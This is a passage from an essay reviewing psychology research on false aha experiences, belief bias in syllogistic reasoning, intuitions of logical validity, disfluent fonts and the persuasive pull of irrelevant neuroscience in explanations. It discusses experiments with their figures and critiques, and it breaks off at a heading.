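Participants came up with the wrong solutions to the magic tricks on their own, so Danek and Wiley couldn't say what had caused the ahas. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to cause such ahas. In one trial, a participant tries to memorize ten gardening words, such as FLOWERPOT, SHOVEL and SEEDLING. GARDENER isn't on the list, but studying the list makes it come to mind more easily, an effect psychologists call semantic priming.

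The participant then gets four anagrams. One contains the letters of ENDANGER, which shares seven of its eight letters with GARDENER. The experimenters have arranged the letters to look like GARDENER, in an order such as GADNENER. The word GARDENER comes to mind, it seems to fit, and the participant presses the space bar, which makes the anagram disappear. She types GARDENER and reports whether she had an aha. The answer is wrong, because GARDENER needs two Rs and the anagram has only one.

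In the first experiment, with 150 students, these lures produced false insights in 37% of trials. The other anagrams, made from words on the list, related words and random words, did so in 7% to 9%. The second experiment, with 150 online participants, removed the gardening list, the misleading arrangement of letters, or both. The table gives the percentage of lure trials with a false insight.

| | Letters arranged to look like the wrong word | Letters in random order |
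|---|---|---|
| List related to the wrong word | 24% | 12% |
| List of unrelated words | 7% | 9% |

Only the combination clearly raised the rate. The other three figures are too close together to tell apart.

Lures make people fail more often, which by itself would produce more false insights. They also make each failure more likely to come with an aha. In the first experiment, roughly 15% of failures on anagrams of random words came with an aha, compared with about 44% of failures on lures. Polishing had the same effect on the unsound arguments in the invented example. In one version of the experiment, participants solved only 4% of the lures and had false insights on 39%. Even if every correct answer came with an aha, at least nine out of ten ahas on those lures were false.

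False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, false insights averaged 5.8 and true ones 6.1 in the first experiment, and 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. That difference is too small for people to tell their own true ahas from false ones. *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023) reports that detailed warnings reduced false ahas but did not prevent them. Checking the letters in each answer would have prevented most of them.

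GARDENER may have occurred to people unprompted, or they may have reasoned that the answers were usually related to the list. Grimmer and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that an answer reached by reasoning wouldn't have come with an aha. This seems to assume that an aha reliably shows how a person found the answer. In either case, the experimenters supplied both parts of the insight, an idea that came easily and a problem it seemed to fit. An author can also supply both, without intending to mislead. The opening pages of an essay make its conclusion come easily to mind, and the last step then only has to seem to lead there.

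### Ahas that carry over to another claim

A person can also have an accurate aha and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tested this in *The dark side of Eureka* (2020) by giving 300 people factual statements with one word scrambled. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", which states a fact that Hasher and colleagues had used in their study of repetition.

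A participant reads a statement about the weight of metals in which "lithium" is scrambled as "ithlium". They solve the anagram, perhaps with an aha, and then rate how true the statement is. The aha is excellent evidence that the word is "lithium", since the letters spell no other common word, but it is no evidence about the weight of metals. The anagram would have had the same solution if the statement had been "ithlium is the heaviest of all metals".

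People gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagram they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was stronger when they reported an aha, with d = 0.629 in the abstract reprinted in *The dark side of Eureka* (Bownds, 2021). The effect of coloured type on city names was about a fifth of that size, though in a different design.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, used fifteen claims about the world whose truth nobody can look up. For example, participants saw "Free will is a powerful ____" and had fifteen seconds to unscramble the missing word from "oinliusl". Then they read "Free will is a powerful illusion", rated its truth from 1 to 12, and said whether they had had an aha experience at the anagram. A control group read the complete claims without anagrams. The experiment had 3,000 participants, in two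 samples of 1,500 so that the second could serve as a replication.

| Average truth rating (1 to 12) | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| No anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram without an aha | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram with an aha | 7.21 | 7.34 |

The same people rated claims almost a point higher when they had an aha than when they didn't. The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Laukkonen and colleagues excluded everyone who had solved none or all of the anagrams, or who had reported an aha on none or all of them, which left 443 people with anagrams and 807 without in the first sample.

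Prior opinions could also affect comparisons between a person's own ratings. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion will probably find "illusion" faster after reading "Free will is a powerful". Her opinion would then produce both the aha and the high rating. Laukkonen and colleagues checked that the most widely believed claims didn't produce more ahas than the least believed ones, but a comparison between claims can't rule out an effect of each person's own opinions.

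Another 1,564 people were recruited for a second experiment, and the analysis used data from 676 of them. One group did the task as before, with hints. Another solved each anagram without seeing the sentence, waited ten seconds and then read the claim. Two more groups solved the anagrams after rating the claims. The first group's ratings averaged 6.94, while the other groups' averages were between 5.90 and 5.98. Finding the missing word of a claim therefore makes people agree with the claim more. This is the firmest result in the paper because all four groups had anagrams to solve and the same exclusion rules.

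The role of the aha is less clear. In the group that saw the anagram and claim together, ratings averaged 7.54 with an aha and 6.60 without. In the group with the delay, they averaged 6.20 and 6.02. The aha made more difference without the delay, and this interaction was significant across all the anagrams. But when people fail to solve an anagram, it is uncertain what they had an aha about, so Laukkonen and colleagues also analyzed the correctly solved anagrams alone. For these, ratings averaged 7.45 and 6.73 without the delay and 6.17 and 5.93 with it, and the interaction was not significant (p = .32).

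Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but still conclude that an aha affects belief only if it coincides with the claim, because its effect was significant without the delay and not with it. That doesn't show that the two effects differ. The delay group also solved the anagrams without seeing the sentence, so their opinions about free will couldn't help them find "illusion". If opinions had produced the ahas in the no-delay group, the results would look much the same. Even when people in the no-delay group had no aha, their ratings were about 0.6 higher than the delay group's, so something other than an aha raised them.

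Laukkonen and colleagues argue that ease of processing can't explain their findings, because a sentence with a scrambled word is harder to read than one without. This objection assumes that people respond to the level of ease, but they mostly notice changes in it, and a sentence abruptly becomes easier when the reader unscrambles its last word. Moroshkina and colleagues, who build on work by Topolinski and Reber, think that this kind of jump produces the aha experience. On their view, ease and insight are not competing explanations here.

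Aha experiences also affect memory judgments. In *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (Peynircioğlu, Wong and Tatz, 2026), 40 students studied a list of words and then said whether each of a series of test words had been on it. Some of the test words appeared as anagrams. The table shows how often the students said "yes".

| Test item | Word was on the list | Word was not on the list | Ratio |
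|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 68% | 35% | 1.9 |
| Anagram solved with an aha | 81% | 56% | 1.4 |
| Anagram solved without an aha | 60% | 41% | 1.5 |

Students said "yes" more often after solving an anagram with an aha than after solving one without, both for words that had been on the list and for words that hadn't. The likelihood ratios in the last column show that a "yes" was weaker evidence that a word had been on the list when the word had appeared as an anagram, with or without an aha. In a second experiment, the anagram was of an unrelated word, and an aha still increased the number of "yes" answers to the test word that followed.

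### The Eureka heuristic

Laukkonen and several of the same colleagues have proposed the Eureka heuristic, a theory meant to explain both accurate and misleading ahas. The theory, as described in *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), is that while a person is stuck, unconscious processes test possible answers against what the person knows. If one fits, an aha draws attention to it and encourages the person to act on it without slower thought. People can't observe the unconscious work, so they use the feeling to judge its outcome. The theory therefore predicts that ahas are reliable when the knowledge behind them is sound, and unreliable when it includes misinformation or false memories. *The Adaptive Function of Insight*, a 2024 book chapter, calls insights "adaptive on average but error prone".

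*Where Does Eureka Come From?* supports the claim that insights can have unconscious sources, since its participants experienced outside help as their own sudden idea. When they got a true hint that they couldn't later report, the odds that they described a correct solution as an insight were 1.87 times as high as without one.

The theory explains errors less well. Grimmer and colleagues' participants presumably knew how to spell GARDENER, and the list of gardening words didn't misinform them but only changed which word came to mind first. The participant who unscrambled "ithlium" solved the anagram correctly but was mistaken about what her feeling of insight referred to. "Unsound knowledge" would have to be defined very broadly to cover both cases. With a definition that broad, the theory would fit any result, since one can always say afterwards that an accurate aha drew on sound knowledge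 and a false one didn't. The theory is testable only where someone can say in advance which knowledge is unsound.

The theory is also of little help to the person having the aha. Laukkonen and colleagues recall that the mathematician John Nash said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ideas. According to the theory, different processes produced the two kinds of ideas. Nash couldn't inspect those processes, though he could check the mathematics by proving it.

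McGuinness and colleagues suspect that ahas are less reliable where problems have no single right answer. They reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks, said whether it had felt like an aha, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, the writers and physicists rated the same ideas again.

| Average creativity rating | At the time | Six months later |
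|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' aha ideas lost value. McGuinness and colleagues call the initial overestimate the "aha glow", and suggest that physicists avoid it because they can compare their ideas with a definite solution. The drop may also have occurred because very high ratings tend to fall when people rate something again, and the writers' aha ideas had started well above the rest. The three sets of ideas that started below 4 all rose. The aha was not worthless to the writers, because they still rated their aha ideas slightly higher than their other ideas after six months. These ratings are also people's opinions of their own ideas, and an idea can be creative without being true.

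Philosophy would be hard to classify under this distinction. A claim about free will is presumably true or false, like a claim in physics, but a philosopher has no more access to a definite solution than a novelist does.

### Ahas at answers one is given

Nearly all of these ahas came to people who were trying to solve something. A reader mostly watches someone else solve it, but can still have an aha. In *Now I Get It!*, 61% of the participants reported at least one while learning a new mathematical concept. Bertrand Russell had a famous one about the ontological argument for the existence of God, an argument he hadn't invented.

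Participants in Moroshkina and colleagues' experiment reported stronger ahas when they were shown the answer to a rebus than when they found it themselves. Their ratings averaged 4.59 when they saw the correct phrase after giving a wrong answer, 4.47 when they saw it after giving no answer, and 3.67 when they solved the rebus. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants were shown answers only to rebuses they had failed to solve, and the ones they solved were presumably easier. But it shows that people can have an aha without finding the answer themselves.

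Salvi and colleagues explain the accuracy of ahas by the completion of unconscious work on the puzzle, but a reader who is shown the answer has completed no such work. The reader may still test the answer against the problem, for example by looking back at the rebus and seeing the gap in "knowledge". The feeling might then reflect how well the answer fits the problem. It could equally reflect how neat the answer is, and when people were shown answers, their aha ratings did rise with how much they liked the rebus.

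Moroshkina and colleagues showed participants only correct solutions, so their experiment doesn't measure how much such an aha is worth as evidence. It gives the numerator of a likelihood ratio. Getting the denominator would require showing some people a plausible wrong phrase and asking about the aha before they learned that it was wrong. If aha ratings for wrong phrases also averaged about 4.5, the aha would be useless to a reader as evidence. If they averaged 2.7, like the ratings for wrong answers that people thought of themselves, the aha would be more informative for readers than for solvers. Unlike readers of philosophy, the participants also knew that they were seeing the official solution, and part of their aha may have been relief at getting it.

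Some ahas in Laukkonen and colleagues' first study of worldviews may be of this kind. In the first sample, participants solved 37% of the anagrams and had an aha at 36%, but did both for only 23%. In another 13% of trials, they reported an aha without having solved the anagram, and they had seen the missing word in the completed claim before reporting it. Some of these ahas were probably false insights about the anagram. Others may have come from reading the word in a claim that nobody can show to be true.

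A puzzle solver gets the puzzle from someone who isn't trying to persuade her of the answer, but a person making an argument supplies both the puzzle and the solution, and can choose or word the puzzle so that the solution fits. Advertisers do this openly. Warren, reporting on the 2020 study for the British Psychological Society, mentions posters on buses and trains that contain a small riddle or take a moment to understand. A passenger who gets one has an accurate aha, because she has understood the poster, but she has learned nothing about whether the product is any good.

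## Whether a valid argument feels different from an invalid one

A reader of philosophy, unlike a passenger solving a riddle on a poster, has an argument to judge, and its conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. If people could sense whether it follows before working it out, their feeling that the argument works would come partly from its logic. The feeling would then be evidence that the argument is valid, but not that its premises are true.

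Take the premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive", and two conclusions that someone might draw from them:

- Some cigarettes are not addictive.
- Some addictive things are not cigarettes.

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises about how categories overlap. Suppose the premises are that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Some addictive things are obviously not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises, because both could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

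### Belief bias

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave syllogisms like these to 120 students in three experiments. Most of the students read the premises inside a passage of about 80 words on a topic such as police dogs. They had to assume everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they said it did.

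| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In each experiment, students more often accepted invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed than valid arguments whose conclusions they didn't. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for this tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion.

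Validity also affected acceptance, but mainly when the conclusion was unbelievable. Students then accepted valid arguments about five to nine times as often as invalid ones, compared with only 1.0 to 1.4 times as often when the conclusion was believable. So a student's acceptance was fairly strong evidence of validity if she didn't already believe the conclusion, but little or no evidence if she did. The higher ratios are imprecise because very few students accepted an invalid argument for an unbelievable conclusion (two out of 24 in the first experiment). Still, they suggest that being persuaded by an argument is stronger evidence of its validity when the argument opposes one's own view than when it supports that view.

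Evans and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. People often take "All A are B" to mean that all B are A, but "No A are B" and "Some A are B" stay true when reversed, so this mistake couldn't have caused the errors. Students who saw the premises without the passage showed the same bias. It also persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that "yes" was correct only if the conclusion followed from the information given.

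Students also explained their answers or thought aloud. In the second experiment, Evans and colleagues recorded explanations from 29 students who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected such an argument did. But students weren't consistently logical or illogical. In the third experiment, each student judged two arguments of this type. Nine of the 16 who accepted one also accepted the other, as did eight of the 16 who rejected the first.

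*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for why logic affects people's judgments more when a conclusion is unbelievable. According to the selective scrutiny account, people examine the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. For example, the premises about cigarettes don't contradict the claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so a student may think she can go by what she believes. If selective scrutiny is right, a reader who finds no fault in an argument for her own view may not have looked for one.

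### Liking valid conclusions

Morsanyi and Handley (2012), in *Logic feels so good-I like it!*, tested whether people respond to validity even when nobody asks them to judge it. They assumed that a person who reads the premises forms a mental model of the situation. On their account, a valid conclusion fits this model, so it is easier to take in. The ease is slightly pleasant, and the person mistakes the pleasure for liking the sentence. In four experiments, people read syllogisms one sentence at a time and rated how much they liked the conclusion. They liked valid conclusions more than invalid ones.

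In 2013, Klauer and Singmann replied that the valid and invalid syllogisms had different conclusions. "Some ice creams are not hot", for example, appeared only as the conclusion of an invalid syllogism, so people's ratings of it might have reflected its content more than the logic. When they showed people the conclusions without any premises, the ratings followed the same pattern as with the full syllogisms, even though nobody can sense whether an argument is valid without seeing its premises.

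They then kept each conclusion and varied the premises, using made-up words such as "vons" as the linking category.

| Invalid version | Valid version |
|---|---|
| No ice creams are vons. | No hot things are vons. |
| Some vons are hot. | Some vons are ice creams. |
| Therefore, some ice creams are not hot. | Therefore, some ice creams are not hot. |

Validity made no detectable difference to liking when Klauer and Singmann assigned the premises at random, so that chance decided whether a person saw the valid or the invalid version of an argument. One of these experiments had 60 participants, who gave 24 ratings each, according to R Documentation's *ks2013.3*, a description of the data.

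Their case was incomplete because they hadn't reproduced Morsanyi and Handley's result with the original pairings either. They had used German translations, which might have had different emotional associations. In *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014) repeated the comparison online with the English materials and native speakers. The 22 people who rated the original syllogisms liked valid conclusions more, but the 57 who rated conclusions with randomly assigned premises did not, and the difference between the two experiments was significant. Singmann and colleagues also pooled three studies with random assignment, and the combined data favoured no effect.

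The reply is convincing for these materials, but the syllogisms were difficult. Singmann and colleagues mention that only 13% of people can produce a valid conclusion from abstract premises of this form. People might still have a feeling for validity in arguments they can follow more easily.

In *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues (2016) tested simpler arguments and randomly assigned their contents for each person. They showed 42 students 144 arguments, with two seconds for each premise, and asked them to rate each conclusion from 1 to 6 by gut feeling.

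| Type of argument | Average liking, valid | Average liking, invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ("If a child is crying, then it is sad") | 4.09 | 2.82 |
| Disjunction ("Either the sky is blue or it is green") | 4.16 | 2.69 |
| Syllogism | 3.58 | 2.89 |

These differences are large, and overall validity mattered about as much as believability. But students might have decided that a correct conclusion was a likeable one. Trippas and colleagues therefore asked another 48 students to rate how bright the text looked, after showing them examples of high and low contrast. Valid conclusions averaged 3.95 and invalid ones 3.68. Actual changes in contrast raised the ratings from 3.48 to 4.15, so validity had about 40% as much effect. A third experiment, with 74 people, gave similar results. Trippas and colleagues argue that nobody would deliberately use logic to judge brightness, so the students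 must have mistaken a feeling that came from the logic for brightness.

### Validity and matching words

Random assignment resolves the objection about ice cream, but the valid and invalid arguments in Trippas and colleagues' study also differed in wording. For example, with the premises "All wines are mips" and "No mips are tools", the valid conclusion was "No wines are tools" and the invalid one was "Some wines are tools". A student could notice that "some" sounds odd after "no" without following the argument.

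In *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* (2022), Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues point out that all the invalid conditionals and syllogisms had a mismatch of this kind, and none of the valid ones did. The invalid conclusions also all contradicted the premises. They therefore added invalid arguments whose wording matched. The examples in this table all start from "If a child is crying, then it is sad".

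| Second premise and conclusion | Logic | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The child is crying, so it is sad. | Valid | Matches |
| The child is sad, so it is crying. | Invalid, but the conclusion could be true | Matches |
| The child is sad, so it is not crying. | Invalid, but the conclusion could be true | Doesn't match |
| The child is crying, so it is not sad. | The conclusion contradicts the premises | Doesn't match |

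The argument "The child is sad, so it is crying" is invalid, because a child can be sad without crying. If people sense validity, they should like this argument less than "The child is crying, so it is sad". If they respond to the wording, they should like both about equally, and more than the other two arguments.

Meyer-Grant and colleagues ran five experiments with about 50 people in each, again using a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the differences in average liking.

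| Experiment | Valid minus contradictory | Valid minus invalid with matching wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditionals | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| 2. Conditionals | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 3. Conditionals, with advance notice of a logic task | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4. Syllogisms | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 5. Syllogisms, with advance notice of a logic task | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The middle column reproduces Trippas and colleagues' result. The differences in the last column are close to zero and none was significant, although the fourth experiment's came very close (p = .051). Combining the five differences, using the standard errors implied by the reported tests, gives a difference of about 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.07. An effect of that size could be real, but it would be too small for anyone to use to tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

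Even the effect of wording depended on what people thought the task was. In experiments 3 and 5, participants learned at the start that a later task would be about logic and that this one was only about liking. They preferred matching wording by 0.13 and 0.19 points, compared with 0.84 and 0.74 in the corresponding experiments without this notice. Meyer-Grant and colleagues think that showing people a whole argument and then asking only about its last sentence suggests to them that the premises should count. Afterwards, 22 of the 49 people in experiment 2 said they had considered validity when rating their liking, compared with 6 of the 51 in experiment 3.

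The same people later rated validity itself. They rated valid arguments 0.31 to 0.41 points higher than invalid ones with matching wording, so they could detect some of the logic when they tried. But matching wording raised these ratings by 2.4 to 3.0 points, so they still relied mostly on the wording.

One possible defence of logical intuition is that participants read "if" as "if and only if". On that reading, "The child is sad, so it is crying" is valid, and people who liked it were responding correctly to the argument as they understood it. Meyer-Grant and colleagues reply that people would then have rated both arguments equally valid, and they didn't. The difference in ratings shows that not everyone read every conditional that way, though some people may have sometimes.

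Matching wording was some evidence of validity in these experiments. Of the eight forms of conditional argument, both valid forms had matching wording, as did two of the six invalid ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which is higher than the ratio for an aha in most of the puzzle experiments. But the ratio is that high only because the experimenters included so many arguments that a careful author would never print. A philosopher who argues invalidly will rarely conclude that some wines are tools after saying that no mips are tools. If nearly all published arguments have matching wording, the ratio for them is close to 1.

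### What remains of logical intuition

Other results also suggest that when people rate liking, they are partly judging validity. Hayes, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Why is logic so likeable?*, found that people rated valid arguments higher than invalid ones for both liking and logic. Meyer-Grant and colleagues report that Hayes and colleagues could explain both kinds of rating with a single underlying dimension, and that working memory predicted performance on both tasks. *People Like Logical Truth* reports that participants who did better on an explicit logic task also liked logically true cases more. The paper suggests that these people may have had stronger logical intuitions, but they may just have been better at working out the logic and more willing to use it.

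The brightness experiments are harder to explain in this way. Meyer-Grant and colleagues didn't repeat them, but point out that those experiments used the same mismatched arguments. They also cite later work by Hayes and colleagues in which the effect of validity on brightness ratings disappeared when the brightness levels were easy to tell apart. They take this to mean that participants had been using the logic deliberately. But the result would also fit misattribution, since a vague feeling may influence people only when the brightness is hard to judge.

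Howarth, Handley and Polito, in *Uncontrolled logic*, told people to judge syllogisms valid or invalid at random. For simple arguments, validity still affected their answers. Since the participants had been told not to reason, they were unlikely to be trying to please the experimenters by being logical. But the wording could have influenced them, as it did Meyer-Grant and colleagues' participants, unless valid and invalid arguments matched equally well.

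Other evidence comes from tasks in which people try to reason correctly. They tend to be slower and less confident when logic and their beliefs support different answers, even if they have little time or are keeping something else in mind. Meyer-Grant and colleagues say their experiments don't address how fast or effortless such responses are. They deny that people respond to logic when they have no reason to think about it. A reader of philosophy usually has a reason, so she may quickly sense a conflict between the argument and her beliefs. This doesn't mean that valid arguments feel better to her than similarly worded invalid ones.

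### Feelings of correctness and second thoughts

Ease from a source other than validity can make reasoning seem correct, whether or not validity itself produces a feeling of ease. In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) showed people sums with patterns of dots in place of numbers. A sum like 12 + 21 = 33 appeared as three groups of dots, and people had to decide quickly whether it was correct. They said "correct" more often when the patterns were symmetrical.

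People accepted both correct and incorrect sums more often when the dots were symmetrical. If this were because symmetrical patterns are easier to count or estimate, people should have accepted incorrect sums less often. The patterns seem to have affected judgments of arithmetic much as legible type affected judgments about cities. People had no time to count the dots, and with a pencil and a few minutes they would get the sums right whatever the pattern.

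The psychologist Valerie Thompson studies the feeling of rightness, the confidence that comes with a first answer and influences whether a person thinks further. In *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook had people give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. People spent longer rethinking answers that felt less right and changed them more often. Answers that came quickly tended to feel more right, so ease in producing an answer could make people less likely to check it.

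This more directly supports something like Nguyen's suggestion that people stop inquiring once things seem clear, although it concerns people's own answers rather than arguments they read.

The feeling of rightness is at least somewhat sensitive to conflict between logic and the intuitive answer. *People Like Logical Truth* cites work by Thompson and Johnson in which the feeling was weaker when the two disagreed, among people with both high and low IQs. A weaker feeling can prompt someone to reconsider, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A student may feel equally uneasy about accepting an invalid argument for something she believes and a valid argument for something she doesn't.

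### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease makes people stop thinking, making a text harder to read might keep them thinking. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming intuition* (2007), using three problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

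Forty Princeton students worked on the problems, some in ordinary type and others in small, pale grey italics. Of those who read ordinary type, 90% got at least one problem wrong, compared with 35% of those who read the grey italics. In another experiment in the same paper, a degraded font improved people's reasoning about syllogisms. Alter and colleagues concluded that struggling to read the text made people less confident in their first answers and led them to think more analytically.

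The large effect first reported for hard-to-read fonts didn't replicate. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people in all. The fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved, and the researchers found no benefit in particular settings, formats or levels of ability. The fonts did slow people down slightly, perhaps because the words took longer to make out. The analysis covered only math problems, so it didn't directly test the claim about syllogisms, but that claim now has much less support.

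The fonts might fail because pale grey italics are an obvious source of difficulty. On Schwarz's account, a reader who blames the type will disregard the difficulty, so she has no reason to doubt her answer. Even if she slows down, the type doesn't show her where the mistake might be, whereas a two-sided explanation would at least give her an objection to consider.

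## Explanations that satisfy without informing

Pale grey type makes a text harder to read without changing its content. Writers can also change the content by adding details that make an explanation feel better but explain nothing. For example, an explanation of why people overestimate what others know might mention the frontal lobe. Readers may then feel that they understand the matter better, even if the frontal lobe plays no part in the reasoning.

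### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 18 psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments and gives one of the items, which is about the "curse of knowledge". People who know that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of others know it too, when only 50% do. Participants read one of four explanations of this overestimate and rated how satisfying it was, from −3 to 3.

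| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | The same, plus a statement that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. | The same, plus the same statement about brain scans. |

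The good explanation gives a reason for the mistake, while the bad one only describes the mistake again. The statement about brain scans is about where something happens in the brain, which doesn't help explain why people guess 80%.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying with it. Taking a neuroscience course hadn't prevented this effect in the students, though 22 people is a small sample.

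*Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people choosing between a good and a bad explanation usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical vocabulary. Several studies have also found that the extra length of explanations that mention the brain doesn't account for the effect.

One theory is that people like explanations that appeal to a more basic science. An experiment in 2016 found the same preference in other fields, for example when an explanation in biology mentioned irrelevant chemistry. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce that result in three preregistered experiments, although some of their materials were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect is weaker than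 psychologists thought and may be changing over time. A well-known finding that pictures of brains make a text more credible has not held up either. After failing to build on it, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people to estimate the effect more precisely.

The original effect, of adding neuroscience to the text of psychological explanations, has held up better. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. The effect was stronger when the same person saw material with and without neuroscience, much as ease of reading matters more when people can notice a contrast. It was also stronger for how satisfied people felt, or how well they thought they understood, than for how convincing they found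 the material. Readers can apparently feel they understand something better without becoming much more likely to believe it.

Additions other than neuroscience also make explanations more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, included more causes, or gave the phenomenon an empty label. Philosophers' old joke about empty labels comes from a play by Molière, in which a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

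### What expertise changes

Väth and colleagues ran two replications. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen, in classes between 2008 and 2022, each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. (A later passage of the paper gives different figures for the same classes, but the good explanation without neuroscience still scores highest.) Adding neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and hardly affected the bad one, which is closer to what Weisberg and colleagues had found with experts. The averages varied a great deal from year to year, and a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about the original groups of 81, 22 and 48, even though those participants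 each rated more than one item.

The second replication was an online study of 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Most rated four explanations, one of each kind. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. The coefficients that Väth and colleagues report imply that, when there was no neuroscience, a typical English-speaking participant of average expertise would rate good explanations above zero about 69% of the time and bad ones 52% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Feeling satisfied was weaker evidence of a good explanation than an aha was of a right answer in most of the puzzle experiments.

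The coefficients also show how the effect of the irrelevant neuroscience sentence depended on expertise. Each number in this table is the factor by which that sentence multiplied the odds of a higher rating, so 1 means it made no difference.

| Level of expertise | Effect of the neuroscience sentence |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 1.5 |
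| Degree in natural sciences | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 0.6 |

Replacing a bad explanation with a good one multiplied the odds by 2.0. For people whose education ended with high school, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain had about the same effect. The figures for individual education levels are rough because they come from a model in which the effect changes smoothly from one level to the next.

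Väth and colleagues found that expertise changed how people responded to neuroscience, but they found no sign that it helped people tell good explanations from bad ones. Some experts with years in academia gave a circular explanation two or three points out of three. Neuroscientists may have learned that mentioning the frontal lobe in a psychological explanation is often padding. If so, they would mark down any explanation that mentions it, even a good one, without necessarily looking harder at the reasoning.

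Other experts did much better. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and in philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that the expert participants' ratings averaged 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones, with standard deviations of 1.56 and 1.97. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 75% of the good explanations and 28% of the bad ones were rated at least 1, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. The materials and the people differed from those in the online study, so training may not be the only reason for the higher ratio. The averages combine philosophers and scientists, so they can't show whether training in argument helps as much as knowing the science.

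The bad explanations are circular, a fault that philosophers learn to look for. The corresponding fault in an argument is a premise that restates the conclusion. Checking for validity won't catch it, since any statement follows from itself. Neuroscience can make such a premise look like a discovery. For example, someone might argue that nobody is responsible for their decisions "because brain processes that nobody controls produce them". This premise may add only the word "brain" to the claim that nobody controls what produces their decisions. The example is realistic, since lawyers often present neuroscience data as evidence about a defendant's responsibility, according to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*.

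### Having to explain

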